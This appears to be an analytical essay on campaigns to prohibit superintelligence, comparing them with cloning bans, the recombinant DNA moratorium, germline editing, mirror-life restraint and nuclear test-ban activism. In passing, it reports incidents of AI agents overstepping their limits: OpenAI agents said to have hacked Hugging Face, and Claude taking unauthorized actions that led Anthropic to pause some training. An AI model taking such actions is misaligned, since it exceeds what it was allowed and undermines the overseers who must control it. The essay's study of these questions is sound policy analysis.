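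The feminists and environmentalists gave the total ban a less religious image, but it is hard to show that they changed any votes. About 60 House Democrats voted for it in 2001, and many of them opposed abortion anyway. George W. Bush's bioethics council offered a compromise close to the feminists' position in July 2002. It unanimously opposed cloning babies, and ten of its 17 voting members recommended a four-year moratorium on embryo cloning, which Congress never enacted.

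Britain avoided this problem by deciding the two questions separately. In November 2001 a court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside existing law, and within about three weeks Parliament banned implanting them in a woman. A separate regulator decided which research to license. The British government had a large majority, so unlike the American government, it didn't need its opponents' consent.

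The deadlock turned out to be fairly harmless. More than a dozen American states passed their own bans, the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over attempts at human cloning, and there has been no confirmed birth of a clone. Cloning a baby was also dangerous, disreputable and not very profitable. A deadlock over superintelligence would be much worse, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on more capable AI and will continue unless somebody stops them.

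### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott in New Orleans. The guest list was secret, and attendees learned who else had come only when they entered the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reprints the start of a report in The Verge. The secrecy was probably wise, because nobody had to explain in advance why they were meeting allies of Steve Bannon or Bernie Sanders.

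The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of this meeting. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), the coalition wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The meeting document, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), credits the institute with the preamble, whose first paragraph is the same in the published version. The AI-safety side therefore supplied at least the opening argument, and its partners agreed to it.

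Three labor bodies endorsed the result: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main American union federation. So did the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. Bannon signed, along with Ralph Nader and Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. The range of the list matters more than its length, because it also includes a travel website, a sports photography business and several organizations that appear twice.

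The coalition reached agreement partly by including principles that mattered to different members. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles, one of which would prohibit superintelligence. Others would make developers liable for harm, forbid companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in changing work. The declaration doesn't rank them, so no signatory has had to say what it would give up for the prohibition. None of the principles covers data centers, perhaps because the unions disagree about them.

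Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies held legally responsible for harm, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The prohibition is about as popular as the other two principles, so partners needn't fear that it will embarrass them. However, because respondents chose between opposing statements, the poll shows which side they prefer but not how much they care.

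### What the partners want

Union leaders have loudly criticized AI without asking for a halt to superintelligence. At a press conference with Sanders in the spring, reported in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous". Two other leaders have made demands that a company could meet while still building superintelligence. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers demanded a fair share of the profits for workers and has pressed for a 32-hour week. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis.

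Unions openly disagree about data centers. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support the Sanders bill to pause data center construction. Construction unions want the work. Residents near the sites object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and nearly all local ballot measures against data centers passed in November.

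On the right, more than 60 allies of Donald Trump, including Bannon, signed a letter in May asking the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release (Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026)). Such a rule would regulate products, so a company could still build superintelligence and keep it in the laboratory unless the rule also covered training and internal use.

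| Partners | Main aim | A law that could satisfy them without stopping superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, ControlAI, Evitable | A halt to superintelligence | None |
| Auto workers, Teamsters, actors | Jobs, pay and control over work | Shorter hours, safety drivers, limits on digital replicas |
| Parents' groups, Institute for Family Studies | Child safety | Liability for chatbots that harm children |
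| Bannon and other Trump allies | Government control over powerful models | Approval before release |
| Food & Water Watch, local residents | Fewer data centers | A construction moratorium |

These differences are less severe than those over cloning. A teachers' union may not care much about a bill that only bans superintelligence, but it has no obvious reason to prefer no law at all. Most of the partners could support one another's demands. However, adding a construction moratorium to the bill would gain environmentalists and lose construction unions, and adding strict liability would lose conservatives who dislike lawsuits. A ban would therefore probably get the widest support in a bill of its own. But the partners would have less reason to work for that bill, and some might leave the alliance once Congress had passed the law they wanted.

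Agreement on a principle can narrow quickly when it becomes a bill. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed the Declaration in March, including its prohibition, and signed the letter to Trump in May, but in September he declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar bill.

Left and right have found it harder to work in one organization than to endorse the same text. Humans First, which grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, held a meeting in a New York church hall in March to show that the two sides could oppose the AI companies together. One organizer was Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement, and a colleague of Bannon's represented the right. A month later, the group relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize Trump's rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. In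 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the joint group was a great idea in theory, but that left and right use different vocabulary and work differently.

Partners can also damage each other's reputations. Some Trump supporters accuse Humans First, a conservative group, of being a front for liberal donors because its early money came from Coefficient Giving. Kremer says the group has taken nothing from Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, and had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she arrived. Even if the charge is false, the group has to spend time answering it.

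### Irreplaceable and the walkout of October 20

By October, Ornstein was organizing for the American group Irreplaceable. Climate activists and leaders from civil rights organizations and national labor unions had launched it in August 2026. The group demands "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", meaning public control over how people use AI, a fair share of its economic benefits, and a halt to systems that threaten human existence. Its careers page mentions preventing superintelligence.

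Irreplaceable wants federal law by January 1, 2030. Its *Our Plan* starts in 2026 with recruiting people who are angry about electricity bills, layoffs and children's use of AI. In 2027, unions, parents, religious leaders and climate groups are supposed to agree on a federal agenda. The group then plans to press candidates in 2028 and the new president and Congress in the first hundred days of 2029. This schedule fits American elections well, but it leaves the hard part, deciding which law they want, until the partners have recruited together for a year. People who joined over electricity bills may be surprised by the law the partners choose. The schedule also assumes that nobody will build superintelligence before 2029.

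Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners for its first big protest, on October 20, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. Only three (Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race) work mainly on AI. None of the 22 is a conservative or church organization. This is awkward for Humans in Control, which presents itself as cross-partisan but now shares a partner list with Schools Drop ICE, a campaign against immigration enforcement. Irreplaceable gave up some of the Declaration's political range to gain partners used to organizing protests together.

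The organizers called for a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules. Rallies took place across 50 cities and campuses, but about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026)). Dozens of students took part at Purchase, a state university campus north of New York City (News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026)). Nobody seems to have published a national total. If every site drew between two and five dozen people, the total was between 1,200 and 3,000.

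National Nurses United alone has more than 200,000 members, and its California affiliate is based in Oakland, across the bay from the rally. Evidently, a partner's endorsement doesn't mean its members will turn up. The rally was on a Tuesday, and nurses can't easily leave a shift, so the turnout is weak evidence of what they think of AI. But a politician can judge the coalition's strength better by counting the people who come than by adding up its partners' membership lists.

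### Whether present harms and extinction risk compete

One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Campaigners have argued for years about whether such concerns help or hinder a campaign about extinction.

The argument became bitter in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Sam Altman, comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* pointed to existing harms, including biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. Many suspected that executives preferred to discuss a hypothetical future machine to draw attention away from the products they were selling. If attention is limited, hearings about extinction leave less time for hearings about harms such as wrongful arrests.

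Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in three survey experiments published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. This is good evidence that worrying about one doesn't simply make people worry less about the other. Editors, donors and congressional committees could still face a trade-off, because they have fixed amounts of space, money and time.

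A campaign to prohibit superintelligence has more reason to fear the opposite problem, in which present harms draw attention away from extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. People can favor a ban on superintelligence when asked, as 69% do, and still care more about their jobs. A coalition that follows its members' priorities will therefore tend to trade away the ban before its other demands.

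Other organizers think the two causes support each other. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer at the London march in February that nobody has to choose between them. Waging Nonviolence recommends linking wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings about extinction, and the Hollywood writers' strike to walkouts by tech workers. Autonomous weapons may help connect the two causes, because they exist today and raise the question of whether humans will stay in control. Transformer cites research by Social Change Lab that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

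Some critics of the companies have moved towards this view. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, argued in 2023 that the real danger was the corporations that control AI, but in 2026 she endorsed the Declaration and its prohibition. The digital rights group Fight for the Future combined the two positions in the title of its 2026 statement, *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. Blaming the companies for both kinds of harm lets people join without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

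Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people are, but a coalition depends on which compromises its members will refuse. An organizer could learn more by asking people who joined over water or jobs whether they would reject a law that met those concerns but left companies free to build superintelligence. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. Irreplaceable could run one among its own recruits before its partners negotiate their agenda in 2027.

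## Scientists, employees and executives who call for a halt to their own work

Unions and churches can bring voters to a campaign, but they don't build AI, and few of their members could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Researchers inside the companies often can, and they can also refuse to do the work. Officials tend to listen to them, as many listened to atomic scientists who warned about nuclear tests, because people who warn against their own livelihood are probably sincere.

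AI staff have rarely used their power to refuse work, and have hardly ever used it to seek a halt. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. He was back within days, but the employees were defending the company's leadership, not asking it to slow down. Google's staff came closer to seeking a halt in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it deleted that pledge in February 2025.

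Insiders often end up with a promise that their company or profession can later withdraw. Most of them want to continue their work once it is safer, and many believe it will do great good. They would also rather write the rules themselves than leave them to legislators who may not understand the work. When scientists call a moratorium, it is therefore likely to end in guidelines they write themselves.

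### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier way to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Other laboratories soon wanted to use it.

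Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories promised not to do these experiments themselves. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, to consider guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. The letter had no legal force, but no one is known to have violated the pause.

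The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Most of the roughly 140 participants were scientists. The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Participants matched the precautions for each kind of experiment to its estimated hazard and backed the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last day, after a full pause of seven months, nearly everyone agreed to resume most of the work under these precautions and to keep the most dangerous experiments on hold.

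NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

Senator Edward Kennedy had already complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got involved when Harvard planned a new laboratory for moderately hazardous gene splicing. In July 1976 the council voted for a three-month moratorium on such work, which it later extended, and set up a review board of residents. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977 but banned the most hazardous class of experiment. Given time and evidence, residents had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, but a city with two famous research universities may not be typical.

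Congress considered about a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. Biologists at the same annual conference where attendees had raised the alarm in 1973 now wrote to Congress to oppose such laws, and none of the bills passed. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no advance approval.

The usual explanation for this relaxation is that tests showed the hazards to be smaller than biologists had feared, and no known epidemic has come from the work. But more money was also at stake. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, a company built on gene splicing, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, committed a minor breach by using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in publicly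 funded institutions need to act early, because it will be too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Germline editing means changing the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm so that any resulting children could pass the changes on. It became practical with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing DNA. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter, chaired the organizing group. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has almost the same two conditions.

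No one was responsible for deciding when the 2015 conditions had been met, so they were easy to reinterpret. In a 2017 report, a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui cited the report to support his own trial, which met hardly any of its criteria. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none had alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

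In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a moratorium with clearer rules. Governments would pledge to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could go ahead if it gave notice, justified its decision and had broad public agreement at home. Governments never adopted this as a joint policy. In May 2025, three organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international halt. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies. Those companies had a commercial reason to support a halt, since they treat people who are already born, and another scandal over edited babies could scare away their investors.

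Other companies want to edit embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised about $30 million in 2025 from backers who included Altman, and said it would study safety before anyone attempted a pregnancy. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio announced similar plans. The law probably restrains these companies more than the disapproval of other scientists does. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and a 2020 survey found that 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions. Scientists can't take full credit for those laws, because many European bans are older than CRISPR.

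Biologists acted much earlier on mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about it in *Science*, though they thought the technology was at least a decade away. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not stop it from spreading. They said nobody should build one or fund the attempt without compelling evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave up the project.

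As of late 2026, nobody seems to have built a mirror bacterium, though no treaty forbids it. Biologists still disagree about how close research should come to creating a living mirror cell. Some would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, because anyone who had one could make many of the other parts. The halt has required fairly little sacrifice so far. Companies can still develop drugs from individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body, and nobody was making money from mirror bacteria.

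| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Germline editing | Mirror bacteria | Leading AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | Few laboratories | Many laboratories | Nobody yet | A few companies |
| Main funding | Governments | Governments and investors | Governments and charities | Investors and sales |
| Commercial stake | Very small | Growing | Almost none | Enormous |
| Result of insiders' calls | Pause of seven months, then guidelines | He broke the norm in 2018 | Halt seems to be holding | No general halt |

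Only one of the three conditions behind the recombinant DNA pause holds for AI. Only a few companies can train the strongest models, so an agreement would need few signatures. But investors fund most of the work, so no agency can enforce guidelines by withdrawing grants, and a company that stops may lose its customers to a rival. AI companies also can't easily separate their useful products from the dangerous one, as mirror-life researchers separate useful molecules from a dangerous organism, because they expect to reach superintelligence by improving the products they already sell.

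### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The 2023 letter that asked AI labs for a six-month pause cited human cloning and germline editing as technologies that society had already paused. Most of its signatories wanted other people to stop their work, whereas Berg's group had promised to stop its own experiments. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. By July, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, none of which required a pause.

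In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research. It is less convincing against the letter's other purpose, which was to give governments time to write rules, because legislators don't need a deceptive model to set up a regulator.

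AI employees made a more modest request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories, asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories worried that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than anyone could control. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter did not call for a stop or even an immediate slowdown, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

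That endorsement suggests that the letter required little of the companies. The letter may still be useful, since a pause without working inspections would probably collapse, and it lets employees see how many colleagues share their fears. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that companies should start designing the tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no individual participant was willing to leave.

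Far fewer employees have publicly backed a ban. Fortune named only two of the employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill in September. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". It's hard to know how many colleagues agree, because supporting a bill that could dissolve one's employer is much riskier than signing a letter the employer also endorses.

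Executives, however, began to use stronger language that month. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Berkowitz presents Musk's support as a surprise, saying Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he had signed the 2023 letter.

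Amodei said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps. First, companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they improve their models, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with China and other authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him describing a global speed limit as a change from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

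The second step may not gain as much time as Amodei wants. He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he also says democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months, half the minimum he hopes for. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which might lengthen the lead. Otherwise, most of the extra time depends on an agreement with China.

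Eleven days after the essay appeared, Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told it, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both asked governments for safeguards, but neither seems to have asked for a halt. Amodei proposed common testing standards and a ban on using AI to build biological weapons. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that it could not ignore the executives "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that such worries were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. Insiders can make officials take a danger seriously, but an official who puts the race with China first can still reject the proposed remedy.

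The leaders of Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies soon promised to police themselves, a familiar alternative to legislation (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Berkowitz had suggested earlier in September that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The biologists who lobbied Congress in 1977 had a similar motive, but they had already kept a real moratorium.

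### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who speak up depend on their employer's tolerance. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI-safety organization.

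A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI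 fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company working on dangerous technology needs rules about confidential material, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But only OpenAI could show what the violation was, and it has kept its explanation vague. None of the three researchers seems to have been campaigning for a halt. They were doing the sort of work on outside scrutiny that Altman had endorsed in September, when he said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in letting in embedded evaluators. Those evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them. The researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

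A campaign that relies on insiders could offer them practical support, such as lawyers and money to live on if they are dismissed. It could also press for legal protection for employees who speak to evaluators in good faith.

### Whether conditional promises have changed anything

Since 2023, Anthropic's statements about stopping have included different conditions, and sometimes no promise at all.

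| Date | Anthropic's or Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training if its safety measures fell behind |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise |
| June 2026 | A real pause needs several companies, notably in the US and China, to stop together under verifiable rules |
| September 2026 | Companies should slow down; Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do |
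| November 2026 | Pausing is "infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic would stop if it decided nobody could build AI safely |
| December 2026 | Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China |

Anthropic's original promise depended only on its own safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without removing the danger. This argument is reasonable, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway.

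Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends voluntary policies by arguing that widespread industry practices can become the minimum that regulators later require. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives this argument some support, since it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind they had already been writing. But the law doesn't require them to pause, so the promise to stop did not become a legal minimum.

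It is easy to read more support for a pause into the later positions than they contain. CNA's headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), presents a statement about what a pause would require as a call for one. In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) then reports his support for a freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if China is his main objection, but he had also written that a pause would delay great benefits, and a global pause would delay them too.

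Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI has never announced that this condition was met, even though several rivals now describe themselves as close to human-level AI and careful about safety. In 2025 it also reserved the right to relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

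The companies have nevertheless changed some of their conduct. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed or restricted some releases, or paused some training and releases, "but neither is stopping". OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing, citing safety work, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. None of these changes depended on a rival agreeing to do the same. Most followed incidents in which the companies' own models misbehaved, and some came while Congress was threatening to act. Conditional promises to pause do not seem to have stopped any training run.

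A conditional promise is also weak evidence of what a company wants. One company might prefer a general pause and race only because its rivals do, while another might hope to continue while its rivals pause. Both can announce that they would stop if everyone else did, and neither has to prove it as long as somebody keeps going. When David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, he was asking for the kind of sacrifice that would distinguish the two. Amodei replies that a company that leads by example can get others to follow, and Altman's quick agreement to admit evaluators is some evidence for that. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead on safety by staying ahead also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

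A company that sincerely promises to stop if its rivals do could publish the agreement it is prepared to sign. The agreement would list the rivals that must sign, the training the company would stop and the inspectors it would let in, and would take effect once the others had signed. Competition law might require the government's permission, but a company can publish a draft and ask for that permission. None of the companies that have made this promise seems to have done so.

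## Crises, elections and allies in government

A company that will stop only when its rivals do is waiting for a government to make them all stop. Governments seldom do this unprompted, because banning a profitable or militarily useful technology means fighting powerful people, while officials risk little by leaving it alone. A disaster, an election or a dispute inside the government can temporarily change those incentives, and a campaign has to win a decision before attention moves elsewhere.

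The time to act after a disaster can be very short. If the extra public interest halved every two months and a law took a year to draft and pass, only 1.6% of that interest (0.5^6) would remain by the final vote. A campaign can shorten the process by having a bill and a sponsor ready beforehand. Otherwise it needs new events to keep people interested.

*How to Save the World*, Meyer's study of movements against nuclear weapons, argues that openings for activists most often come from disagreement among experts and officials. Factions argue among themselves while each expects a hearing, but a faction that expects to lose turns to the public for help, giving previously ignored activists well-informed allies. Meyer thinks such shifts explain the size of these movements better than new tactics do. Since organizers can't know which moments will matter, they have to try far more often than they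 succeed.

### Nuclear power in four democracies

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tested the importance of government institutions in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) by comparing movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. People in all four countries were worried about the technology at about the same time. Kitschelt asked how easily outsiders could get their demands into the political system and how well the government could carry out its policies.

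| | Outsiders get in easily | Outsiders find it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Government carries out its policies | Sweden | France |
| Government often gets stuck | United States | West Germany |

Opponents of nuclear power mostly lobbied, petitioned, sued and campaigned in elections where the political system was open to outsiders, and more often occupied building sites and clashed with the police where it was closed to them. In Sweden, a party opposed to nuclear power led the government from 1976, and after a referendum in 1980 parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. The French government kept building reactors and conceded very little. Opponents in the United States and West Germany never won a national decision against nuclear power in those years, but they delayed individual plants until many became too expensive.

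According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, protest was equally widespread in France, so a lack of protest does not explain France's result. In the same article's account, West German opponents made good use of the courts and the powers of the federal states, which makes West Germany look more open than it does in Kitschelt's table.

With only one country in each box, any other difference between the countries could explain the results. France, for example, had little domestic oil or coal. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined 18 wealthy countries and found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and how achievable the movement's goal was. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* argues that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to change policy. Sweden's parliament later dropped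 the deadline, and six of the country's twelve power reactors still run.

The American stalemate helped opponents of nuclear power because a utility can't build a reactor without a permit. No American company needs a permit to train an AI model, so training can continue during a stalemate, and divided government makes a ban hard to pass.

### From the Bravo test to the testing pause

The campaign against nuclear tests also began with an accident. On February 28, 1954 (Greenwich time), the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers had expected a yield of 8 megatons, but it produced 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. A military analysis found that such a bomb could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life, according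 to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003).

The tests themselves kept people interested. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, or about three a month. The explosions produced strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It fell on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in American wheat and milk by 1959. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had been rising in the teeth of children born during the 1950s. Parents could understand this danger even if they couldn't judge an argument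 about deterrence.

Several kinds of campaigners used the evidence. The chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, warned of leukemia and genetic damage, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, had started two months earlier with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. A later advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." On November 1, 1961, women across the United States left their homes and jobs for a day to demand an end to the arms race. The organizers, who became Women Strike for Peace, claimed 50,000 participants in about 60 cities.

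Adlai Stevenson made the first attempt to turn the fear into votes. As the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, he called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests and lost badly to Dwight Eisenhower. But Eisenhower already saw a problem with world opinion. In May 1954 he had told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Within his administration, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to continue testing, while Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that "the slight military gains" would be "outweighed by the political losses", as PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* reports.

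Two events strengthened Dulles's side. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 led Eisenhower to bring scientists into the White House, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that inspectors could monitor a test ban and that a ban would leave the United States ahead. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which made the United States look like the obstacle. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on a monitoring system. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing the day after they finished.

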